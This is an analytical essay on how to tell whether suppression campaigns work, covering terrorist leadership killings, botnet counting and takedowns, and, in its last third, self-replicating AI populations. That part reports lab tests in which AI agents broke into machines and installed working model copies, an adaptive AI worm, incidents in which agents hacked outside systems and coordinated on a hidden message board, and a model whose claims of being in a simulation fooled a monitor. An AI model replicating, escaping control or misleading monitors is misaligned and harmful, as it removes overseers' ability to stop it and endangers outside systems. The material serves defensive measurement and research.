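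Analysts could test the argument with three measures, one of which is the time to refill a post. Al-Qaeda took about six weeks to name Ayman al-Zawahiri as bin Laden's successor, which Price thought odd for a group that knew its leader was the world's most wanted man. Islamic State named a new leader within a week of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's death in October 2019. Announcement dates are only a rough guide, because a group may choose a successor long before it names him. Al-Qaeda had announced no successor three years after an American drone killed Zawahiri in 2022, though somebody was presumably running it. Captured letters and prisoners' accounts would give better dates, especially for lower posts.

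The second measure is how experienced the successors are. For each new commander, analysts could record his years in the group, the number of men he had led and whether he had worked with the person he replaced. If average time in the group falls from eight years to two during a campaign, the campaign is removing experienced people faster than the group can train them. If it stays at eight, the group still has enough experienced deputies to replace the commanders it loses.

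The third is the complexity of attacks, which comes closest to the harm that matters. Analysts could record how many sites a group attacked at once, how many people took part, how far they travelled and how many bombs worked. Regan notes that more than half of the major terrorist plots against the West between 2004 and 2011 had links to Pakistan, where al-Qaeda's leaders could train and coordinate people. If such plots later became fewer and cruder, that would be evidence of lost skill, although better border controls and police work would also have contributed.

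A group may also switch to simple attacks for its own reasons, so the best test would again compare drone strikes that killed commanders with strikes that missed. If the dead commanders' successors had less experience, and their units' attacks became simpler over the next six months than those of units whose commanders escaped, that would be evidence that the killings had a real effect. Besides the list of names, the test requires a register of when each post fell vacant, when someone filled it, and what that person had done before.

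## Counting infected computers and botnet takedowns, 2007 to 2025

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. Criminals use botnets to steal bank details, send spam or flood websites with traffic. A newly infected computer can replace a lost one within minutes, whereas a new commander has to learn his job. Before researchers began experimenting with AI-driven worms, botnet takedowns were the main example of a campaign against a population of software.

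In the simplest botnet design, each infected machine regularly contacts a control server, which collects stolen data and sends out instructions. Defenders can seize that server. They can also take over the internet address the machines contact and point it at their own server, which is called sinkholing. Sinkholing cuts the machines off from the criminals and gives the defenders a list of victims, but the malicious software stays on every machine.

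### Machines ever seen and machines active now

In the 2000s the press and security companies published very different sizes for the same botnets. Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007), in *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)*, blamed the lack of an agreed definition. A botnet's footprint is the number of machines it has ever infected, and its live population is the number connected at one moment. Some of the botnets they tracked had infected more than 100,000 machines but usually had only a few thousand online at once, because machines came and went quickly and a control server could handle only so many connections. A footprint can never fall, so it cannot show that a takedown worked.

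In January 2009 a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, measured both figures for Torpig, a botnet that stole bank and credit-card details. Every week the infected machines calculated a new domain name from the date and tried to contact their control server there. The team worked out the formula and registered the names for the next three weeks before the criminals did. For ten days the machines reported to the team's server every 20 minutes. *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2011) gives three figures that could each be taken as Torpig's size.

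| What the team counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Network addresses that made contact in ten days | 1,247,642 |
| Infected machines that made contact in ten days | 182,914 |
| Infected machines online at once (median) | 49,272 |

The number of addresses is so high because many internet providers give a customer a new address every time he connects, or even more often. One machine used 694 addresses in ten days. The practice varies by country, so counting addresses also distorts comparisons between countries. Italy had more than twice as many infected addresses as the United States but fewer infected machines. Sharing lowers the count, because all the computers in an office may use one public address. The team could tell the machines apart because Torpig gave each an identifier based on its hard disk.

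A defender who counted addresses before a takedown and machines online afterwards could report a 96 per cent reduction without cleaning any computers. Counting addresses works well over short periods, though. Within any one hour, the two counts differed by only 1.3 per cent, because few machines changed address that quickly.

The team lost control on 4 February, when the criminals sent out an update with a new formula for the domain names. That November about 50,000 machines were online at once, as many as before. The team had taken over the botnet to study it, not suppress it, and chose not to send a command to delete Torpig because it might have damaged people's computers. But the takeover shows that defenders can control a whole botnet for ten days and leave its live population unchanged. Torpig infected about 49,000 new machines in those ten days. If it kept up that pace, it must have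 lost machines almost as fast.

### Fakes, bystanders and other researchers

Storm, a botnet that spread through spam from early 2007, was harder to count because it had no single meeting point. Its machines found one another through a file-sharing protocol, and each kept a list of some of the others. A team at the University of California, San Diego, wrote a program that requested each machine's list, contacted everything on it and repeated the process. *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* (Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues, 2008) reported that simply counting a day's identifiers gave more than 900,000 infected machines and counting addresses gave more than 300,000. The true number was probably below 40,000.

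Some of the excess in counts of the Storm botnet came from uninfected computers. Until October 2007 Storm used the same network as ordinary file-sharing programs, and in one 24-hour sample only 35 per cent of the participants were infected. Other entries were fake, including about 5,000 forged machines that appeared at once on 10 March 2008 and did not answer when the research team's program tried to contact them. In April the team identified seven other outside parties in the network, including one in Germany that flooded it with thousands of false addresses. The team's own program used a new random identifier for every message, so a careless observer would have mistaken it for millions of infected machines.

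Researchers were interfering with one another as well as with Storm. In *Storm*, Enright, Voelker and colleagues describe an attack from addresses in China that nearly disabled the San Diego program in late 2007. They also repeat a security conference joke that Storm would one day shrink to a handful of real machines, with an army of researchers still fighting over them.

The team could eventually tell real machines from fakes because Storm's programmers had mistakenly used a random-number generator that could produce only 32,767 different identifiers. Anything with another identifier was an impostor. The test works only until the impostors notice the flaw. Kanich and colleagues warned that criminals could also exploit such filters by making some infected machines behave like researchers' fakes, so that defenders would not count them.

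Better detection could also make a botnet appear to grow. Many infected machines sat behind home routers that blocked messages from unfamiliar machines. On 28 January 2008 the team changed its program so that these infected machines were more likely to contact it first and keep communicating with it. The number of active machines it recorded rose 64 per cent, from 22,833 the day before to 37,472 the day after, and nearly all of that increase must have come from the new method.

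Security companies also had reasons to prefer high estimates of botnet size. In March 2011 the European Union's network security agency said that published botnet sizes were inaccurate and that there was a strong incentive to exaggerate them, according to eWeek's *Botnet Sizes Exaggerated to Gain More Funding for Defenses*. The figure of 200,000 heroin addicts in New York had persisted in official reports for a similar reason.

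Help Net Security's *The difficulties in sizing up botnets* explains that researchers repeat their counts partly to find out whether their efforts are working. Comparing the counts fails if different people make them each time. Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements* reports that estimates of a botnet of Apple computers ranged from half a million to a million on a single day in 2012. One security firm later reported that infections had dropped to tens of thousands, while another still found 700,000 machines contacting the criminals.

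### Emotet and LockBit

On 27 January 2021 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced that an operation by eight countries had disrupted Emotet, which it called the world's most dangerous malware. Emotet's operators sold other gangs access to the computers they had infected. Police seized the control servers and redirected the infected machines to police servers. Through those servers they sent the machines an update with a timer that deleted Emotet on 25 April.

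Emotet returned in November 2021, when computers infected by another botnet, TrickBot, began downloading a new version of it. Police had removed the machines, but most of the people who built Emotet were still free and had partners who could help them rebuild it.

The ten-month gap was a real gain, and the new botnet was probably much smaller. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. By March 2022, the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 since the botnet returned. Both counts are cumulative, and Lumen's covers a shorter period, so the comparison is only rough.

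LockBit was a ransomware group that locked victims' files and demanded payment to release them. On 20 February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and other forces announced that they had taken over its systems. Within a week LockBit was naming victims on a new website. In May the agency reported that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 per cent. It also said that the group had padded the new site with old victims and other gangs' attacks. A count of the names on the site would therefore have made the operation look like a failure.

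The agency was assessing its own operation, but some outside evidence also suggests it had an effect. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments to all groups fell by about a third in 2024. Some of that decline came from victims refusing to pay and from the collapse of another large gang. LockBit's former partners also moved to competitors such as RansomHub, so a fall in LockBit's attacks overstates the benefit to the public. LockBit released a new version of its software in September 2025.

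### Police action against attack services, 2016 to 2019

The most careful studies of this kind of policing are about services that sell denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website or home connection with traffic. Sellers call these services "booters" or "stressers". Customers pay about $10 to $20 a month, and many are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

In April 2018 Europol announced that police had dismantled Webstresser, the largest of these services, which it linked to more than four million attacks. Sophos' *Access denied world's largest denial of service site busted* (2018) reported that at least four administrators had been arrested. *Booting the Booters* (2019), by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, found that the number of attacks worldwide fell 21 per cent below the expected level, but only after a fortnight and only for three weeks. Attacks on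 targets in the Netherlands rose by 146 per cent, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

Their main evidence came from decoy servers. In one common kind of attack, the attacker sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. Researchers at Cambridge had set up decoys that appeared open to this abuse and had been recording the victims since 2014.

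A raw count would have been misleading because attacks were growing by about 1 per cent a week and also followed the school calendar. Collier and colleagues therefore estimated the number they would otherwise have expected each week:

expected attacks = e<sup>constant + 0.010 × weeks + seasonal adjustment + β</sup>

β applies only during a suspected disruption. For the FBI's seizure of 15 domain names in December 2018 it was −0.393, which means attacks were 32 per cent below the expected figure (e<sup>−0.393</sup> is 0.68). With attacks growing at 1 per cent a week, an action that kept them level for ten weeks would have left them about 10 per cent below the expected figure by the end.

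| Event | Attacks compared with expected level | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its section for attack services, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man linked to the vDOS service, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

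The longest effect came after HackForums closed the section where services advertised and users compared them. Its owner did so after a phone call with an FBI agent, without any seizure. Court cases had no consistent effect. The Mirai sentencing coincided with other disruptions, and several other prosecutions had no visible effect in the data.

The team looked for unusual drops and then matched them to events, which makes coincidental matches more likely than if they had listed the events first. They acknowledged that something unknown could have caused a drop. Differences between countries give the matches some support. The Webstresser seizure, for example, had clear effects in the United States and much of Europe but not in Russia, where arrests in the West are less of a threat.

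Their comparison of Britain and the United States is stronger. From December 2017 to June 2018 the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements, shown only in Britain, that told people searching for these services that attacks were illegal. During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew slightly faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the advertisements ended. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds and added nothing to the agency's tally of arrests or seizures. A British sentencing in the month the campaign began may have contributed, but other sentencings had only brief effects.

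### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 attack services, about half of those operating. On 5 May 2023 police seized 11 services, nine of them for the second time. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied both operations in *Assessing the Aftermath*.

Of the 48 services, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 of those seized in May returned, typically in under two days. Most returned under a nearly identical name, but the revived sites had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals.

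The researchers tracked attacks through two separate sets of decoys, alerts from customers of the security company NETSCOUT, and the totals that the services advertise. All four measures fell after the December seizures. The last column shows the paper's published coefficients as percentages, converted with the formula above.

| Source | Weekly attacks before and after | Raw fall | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
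|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, reflected and similar attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Services' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 18% | 13% |

The services claimed far more attacks than anyone else recorded, so only changes in their totals are informative. Even the adjusted figures may be too high, because attacks often fall around Christmas. Two of the four sources showed a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there had been no seizures. Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound.

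The effect lasted about six weeks. *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the research, reports that attacks had recovered by February 2023 and in some data had passed their earlier level. An official who checked only in early January would have seen a large success and missed the recovery. The May seizures had no clear effect on attacks.

Visits to the seized services and their successors never recovered, so anyone who measured only those services would have concluded that the operation had worked. Attacks resumed through other services, much as cocaine traffickers switched from fast boats to container ships. The two largest services, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both operations, and new small services made up the rest.

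The December seizures brought some lasting gains. Almost half of the seized services stayed closed, and two of their operators openly gave up and tried to sell their software or find other programming work. The National Crime Agency had also set up fake attack services to catch customers looking for a new one. These sites drew only about 7,000 visits and were largely deserted after a week, but HackForums users began warning one another about them and seemed more afraid of arrest than they had been five years earlier. If those changes reduce the number of new customers, the benefit would take years to appear, and the attack data end in June 2023. Police seized another 27 services in December 2024.

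### Checking the instruments

The researchers were involved in the campaign. They had tested and ranked the services before the seizures, and they ran the web page that visitors to the seized sites saw. But the police had no control over what the decoys and NETSCOUT recorded, and the researchers' results did not make the police look good.

Collier and colleagues also measured their decoys' detection rate directly against Webstresser's own records of its attacks between October 2017 and February 2018. The decoys had picked up 97 per cent of attacks that used three common methods, but only 33 per cent of all the attacks that probably bounced traffic off other servers. MACV had tried something similar in 1967 with captured account books, but from far fewer records.

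The services' own totals needed a different check, because a service could inflate its total to look busy and attract customers. One had started its counter at 150,000. Collier and colleagues looked for signs that totals were made up, such as all being multiples of the same number, and tested whether they varied as real counts do. The ten busiest services passed. Their totals also fell at the same times as the decoys' counts, and for about as long.

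From March 2019 the two sources disagreed. The number of attacks recorded by the decoys levelled off after the FBI's December operation, while the services' own totals kept growing. Collier and colleagues concluded from their research among users that customers were moving to attacks sent directly from botnets, which the decoys could not detect. If they had used only the decoy data, they might have credited the FBI with a lasting reduction in attacks.

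## Self-replicating AI as a population, 2023 to 2026

Emotet came back within ten months because most of its builders were still free. AI researchers worry about software that would not need such people because it could break into computers, install working copies of itself and solve problems along the way. As of early December 2026, nobody has found a self-sustaining population of such software. But in laboratory tests that year, AI systems carried out each step, and in separate incidents AI agents broke into real computers without permission.

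### From one escaped system to many

In December 2023 Megan Kinniment and colleagues at the organisation now called METR published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer. The researchers wanted to know whether an agent could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new circumstances, a combination they called autonomous replication and adaptation. Their agents completed only the easiest of 12 relevant tasks.

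That work was about what one system could do. In November 2024 METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). After escaping, agents have to keep evading shutdown for as long as anyone is looking for them. Most of them could be shut down without ending the threat if the survivors replaced them. The outcome therefore depends on whether replacements keep up with losses, as it does for a guerrilla army.

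In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. They divided replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, smuggling out a model's weights (the files of trained parameters that make up the model), setting the model up on new computers, and staying there for a long time. The five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many parts of it. The institute thought an agent with all these abilities might be only a nuisance, like a stubborn spam bot, or might enable costly cyberattacks, and that the damage could be hard to reverse.

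On RepliBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries at a task in 15 of the 20 groups. Ten tries are generous, because a model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten. RepliBench also scored its tasks separately, and an agent that completes each of four steps 70 per cent of the time completes all four in a row only 24 per cent of the time.

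Anthropic and OpenAI both gave replication less weight in their safety rules over these years. Anthropic first listed it as an ability that would trigger stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Air and colleagues, who report both changes, also cite the AI Security Institute's finding that success on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, although no model had tried to replicate without prompting.

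### What counts as a copy

The distinction between a botnet's footprint and its live population should also be made for an AI population. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count only active copies, each of which is a running AI system that can help to add others. Stored weights don't count, nor does a hijacked computer with no such system running on it. If an agent moves from one server to another, the population stays the same. A controlling agent and the helpers it directs count as one copy if they act as one system.

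Under their definition, a population can also grow without copying anything. An agent can add a member by persuading a system that is already running to join, and a defender who looked only for stolen weights would miss the new member.

Some agents would need to copy very little data to replicate. According to *personality self replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, text files of about 50 kilobytes define agents such as those built with the OpenClaw framework. The weights of the largest model in Air and colleagues' experiments take up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much. An agent that carries only its text files still needs a model to run on. A company can cut off an agent that uses its paid service, but nobody can cut off an agent that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

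### Breaking in and installing a copy

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested breaking in and copying together. An agent started on one machine and had to get into another through a flaw in a website the researchers had built. It then had to install a model there, along with the software needed to run it, and get the model to answer requests. The researchers told the agents to do this, so the results measure the agents' ability to replicate, not their inclination to do so.

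| Model | What it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
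| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Three other models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and a smaller Qwen, never produced a working copy.

The most quoted result is the rise in the success rate from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, but Claude was installing Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, rather than copies of itself. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own servers, where the agents could not access them. The next break-in would therefore depend on Qwen's skill, and on these figures an outbreak that Claude Opus 4.6 started with an 81 per cent success rate would continue at 19 per cent.

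Leaving out refusals makes sense for estimating what a malicious person could do, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. But it makes some models look more successful than they were as tested, since GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-122B both refused more than half the time.

A run also counted as a success once the new model answered requests, whether or not it could attack another machine, so some of these copies may not have been active. In a stricter version, the agent also had to launch an attack on the next target from the new machine, and 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B succeeded. At that rate, a copy would need about 16 attempts to make another. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 16 attempts might take 8 to 16 hours, if easy targets never ran out.

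The team also ran one chain outside its containers, on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Given a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B moved through the other three machines in 2 hours 41 minutes, installing itself and starting a new agent on each. The researchers then stopped the chain.

They expect the main practical obstacle to be a shortage of targets. Each test machine had one easy flaw, no defences and a GPU (the kind of chip that runs large models) with enough memory for the job. Few servers on the public internet have such a chip. The agents also had a known target, whereas an agent at large would have to find one.

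### A worm in a laboratory network

A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested how a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread across a network. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of methods for getting in, so defenders can stop one by repairing the flaws it uses. This worm used an open-weight model to work out a different way into each machine.

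The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines resembling a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm on one machine outside this group and left it alone for seven days. On average it identified the weakness of 31.3 machines, took control of 23.1 and started a running copy on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. The paper also says that the worm took over 73.8 per cent of the network, but the correct figure is 70 per cent. The worm took over 73.8 per cent of the machines whose weakness it had identified.

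Only 44 per cent of individual attempts to take control succeeded, but the copies shared passwords, divided up targets and tried again where others had failed. Copies on uncleaned machines could also reinfect cleaned ones, so a campaign that counted cleaned machines could count the same one repeatedly. Police had a similar problem in May 2023, when most of the attack services they seized were revivals of ones they had seized the previous December.

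Guan and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining threats of this type are no longer theoretical, but their evidence that the worm can sustain itself comes from two separate tests. In the first, only five of the 33 machines represented computers with a GPU. Copies on the other machines had to query a model running elsewhere, and in the main runs the researchers supplied the GPUs for that model. In the second test, with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm set up its own model and a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts. It probably could have spread through the network while running its own models, but the weeklong runs do not show how fast it would have spread on stolen computing power alone.

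Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had antivirus software or active monitoring, but the team also deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. The worm spread roughly linearly at first and then slowed. If each copy had made new ones at a steady rate, the number of copies would have grown exponentially, though a network of 33 machines is too small to show which pattern would hold on the internet.

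The worm could rewrite its own code, and sometimes did, so the researchers could not rely on its logs to count copies. They checked each machine independently for a running agent and counted a copy only where the check and the logs agreed. Defenders in a real outbreak could do this only for machines they already knew about and had permission to inspect.

### Television boxes and smart ovens

In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a replicator might not need expensive chips. They looked at cheap internet-connected devices, which often have poor security.

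Researchers first split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. No single box had enough memory for the model. *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, a second. At that speed, a 400-token answer would take about 17 minutes.

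The same article applies this arrangement to Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak. If each copy of a model needs 15 devices, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies. Together, the devices would have the computing power of about 40 H100 data-centre chips. A press release that counted every infected device as an active copy would therefore overstate the number of copies fifteenfold, even without the errors that affected estimates of botnet size.

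In a separate experiment, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put a worm on one of them. Using GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could manage individual steps but failed to combine them. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model, one part of the job, rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. A population that passes on notes could become harder to suppress without anyone improving the underlying model.

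The tests were simplified, with some security steps removed, according to *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, in a post that Nolan quotes. He is right that the result is weak evidence about models' ability to break into protected devices. Palisade and Guan's team had tested break-ins, though on easy targets, and this experiment tested whether a model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware.

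A more serious doubt is whether GLM-5.2 installed copies of itself. 华尔街见闻 says that the fifth trial reached seven machines and that GLM-5.2 was spreading a model with 8 billion parameters, not itself. If it was, the eight machines ended up with working AI models that probably could not have continued the spread alone, since Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer still made mistakes when they attempted the whole process. Most of those machines might not count under the definition of an active copy.

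Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They also expect a replicator made from such models to be slow, doubling its numbers over days. A population that doubled every three days would grow from one copy to about a thousand in a month. But a test on eight laboratory machines cannot measure the doubling time on the internet, which would depend on how many devices were vulnerable and how fast owners or defenders removed the copies.

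### What the first real incidents show about detection

Anthropic said in October that it had found no fully uncontrolled self-replicating program, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (凤凰网, 2026). Crawley and Tanaka write that nobody has yet observed the runaway growth they describe. But AI agents have attacked outside computers without permission, and the search for those cases gives some idea of how hard it would be to count a rogue population.

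In July 2026 it emerged that agents at OpenAI had hacked third-party systems. This became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident; Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. Crawley and Tanaka report that the agents created a message board inside OpenAI's infrastructure, where they shared discoveries about security flaws and coordinated their attacks. OpenAI and METR each published an investigation on 26 August. Crawley and Tanaka also use the incident as their example of a population that grows by recruiting agents that are already running. A search for copied weights would not have found these recruits, but the message board was evidence of them, and it was on servers that OpenAI controlled.

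On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, which happened while its models were taking cybersecurity tests. The prompt told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

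Anthropic had found these incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did and wrote during a run) from tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. The search overlooked some transcripts. In August, while gathering records to show METR, staff discovered that the overlooked transcripts also came from tests with internet access. According to a later Anthropic assessment, they contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

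Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four again is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search with a 70 per cent chance of spotting each incident would find all four about a quarter of the time. The total also depends on what counts as an incident. Four runs of one model attacked the same target and were counted once, so the four incidents involved seven runs. The total excludes another incident that the AI Security Institute reported from its own testing, and anything Anthropic judged less severe.

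Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have caught the other incidents tested but missed the most serious one, which involved Mythos 5, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. Other safeguards, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have stopped that incident.

Investigators found these incidents under far better conditions than a rogue population would offer. The models were running for a company that recorded nearly everything they did. According to Anthropic, each incident involved a single copy working alone, and none tried to hide its actions. A copy on somebody's television box would leave no transcript for investigators to search. If the count of known incidents can rise from three to four because somebody looked in another folder, a rise in the number of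 known rogue copies might also reflect only better searching.

### A model of growth and decline

In an October 2026 paper, Crawley and Tanaka, of Harvard University and NTT Research, adapt an equation from ecology as a way to think about when such a population would grow. The equation's terms correspond closely to the replacement balance.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of active copies |
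| τ | Average length of one attempt to add copies |
| q | Chance that one copy, working alone, succeeds in an attempt |
| κ | Average number of copies added per existing copy after a success |
| μ | Share of existing copies lost during one attempt |

Additions include new systems that the population starts and existing ones that it recruits. A copy is lost when it runs out of computing budget, loses access to the machine or account it was using, or when someone finds it and shuts it down. If every copy works alone, the population changes at the rate

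τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows when q, the chance that a replication attempt succeeds, is greater than μ/κ, where μ is the fraction of copies lost in the time an attempt takes and κ is the average number of copies a success adds. If μ is a fifth and κ is two, attempts must succeed more than 10 per cent of the time. Doubling the number of copies doubles both the additions and the losses, so ten copies and ten thousand grow or shrink at the same average rate.

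Cooperation changes this because many copies can succeed where one would fail. In the second version of the model, all N copies work on one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κN copies:

τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

The population now grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ, and p(N) rises with N. To estimate how quickly it rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of choices. Each additional level of the tree multiplies the number of paths to explore, so doubling the number of copies takes the search only a little deeper. They assume that each step deeper solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved. With N<sub>ref</sub> as the size of a population that somebody has tested and p<sub>ref</sub> as its success rate, this gives

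p(N) = 1 − (1 − p<sub>ref</sub>)(N/N<sub>ref</sub>)<sup>−β</sup>

The exponent β, the collaboration gain, measures how much extra copies help. Every doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2<sup>−β</sup>. The critical population size is the value of N at which p(N) equals μ/κ:

N<sub>crit</sub> = N<sub>ref</sub> ((1 − p<sub>ref</sub>)/(1 − μ/κ))<sup>1/β</sup>

Below a critical number, the copies disappear faster than they can add others. Above it, the population grows, although no individual copy has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone. In the paper's example, 16 copies succeed 10 per cent of the time but need a 20 per cent success rate to grow in number. The critical size is about 463. A laboratory that tested only 16 copies would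 see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that larger ones were safe. The two researchers therefore want developers to increase the number of agents gradually and measure the group's performance at each size.

They call their work a "toy theory" and say that it is not meant to make precise predictions. It depends on several assumptions:

- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the population grows.
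- Computers, passwords and recruitable systems do not run short.
- Copies share their discoveries and mostly avoid duplicating work.
- A success adds copies in proportion to the size of the population.
- Each copy faces the same risk of loss however many others there are.

Growth depends heavily on the assumption about additions, which fits a case where one discovery, such as a flaw in a common device, lets every copy add others. If the copies instead break into a single server with room for 50 more, they gain 50 whether 100 or 1,000 of them worked on it. Larger populations then gain less per member, and growth eventually stops. Crawley and Tanaka also consider coordination bottlenecks, which raise the critical size or make growth impossible at any size, depending on their severity.

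There is little evidence for the value of β. The best public figures found on cybersecurity come from OpenAI's tests of 1, 4 and 16 agents on finding working attacks for known software flaws. The curve fits those results, but many other curves would fit three points per setting just as well, and small differences in β change the critical size a lot. The tests also did not require agents to add members to a population. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, far more than anyone has publicly tested on cybersecurity tasks.

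The assumption of a constant risk of loss is probably wrong for a population that people are hunting. A thousand copies are easier to detect than ten, and police and security companies tend to go after the largest botnets first. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting μ vary with N to account for this. If the risk rose steeply enough with size, a population that had passed the critical size would stop growing at some higher number, where losses again matched additions.

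## What would show that suppression of an AI population is working

Nobody has yet had to suppress an AI population. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates break-ins and break-outs by AI agents, which have already happened, from a full escape, which remains hypothetical. If a full escape happened, companies and governments would start shutting copies down, and officials would soon announce totals. They could not tell from those totals whether the population was shrinking, and most of the figures that would show this require preparation.

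### Why takedowns can rise as a campaign fails

Suppose a population has 10,000 active copies, and each adds 0.20 new copies a week on average. If a campaign removes 15 per cent of the copies each week, it removes 1,500 in the first week, while the population gains 2,000. The population starts the second week with 10,500 copies and loses 1,575. The takedown count has risen by 5 per cent because the population has grown by that much.

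A better campaign removes 25 per cent of the copies each week. It removes 2,500 in the first week, and the population falls to 9,500, so it removes only 2,375 in the second.

| Week | Copies, losing 15% a week | Removed | Copies, losing 25% a week | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 10,500 | 1,575 | 9,500 | 2,375 |
| 7 | 13,401 | 2,010 | 7,351 | 1,838 |
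| 10 | 15,513 | 2,327 | 6,302 | 1,576 |

From the seventh week, the failing campaign reports more takedowns each week than the successful one. Over ten weeks, the failing campaign removes about 18,900 copies and the successful one about 20,100, but the failing campaign ends with about 16,300 copies still running, compared with about 6,000 for the successful one.

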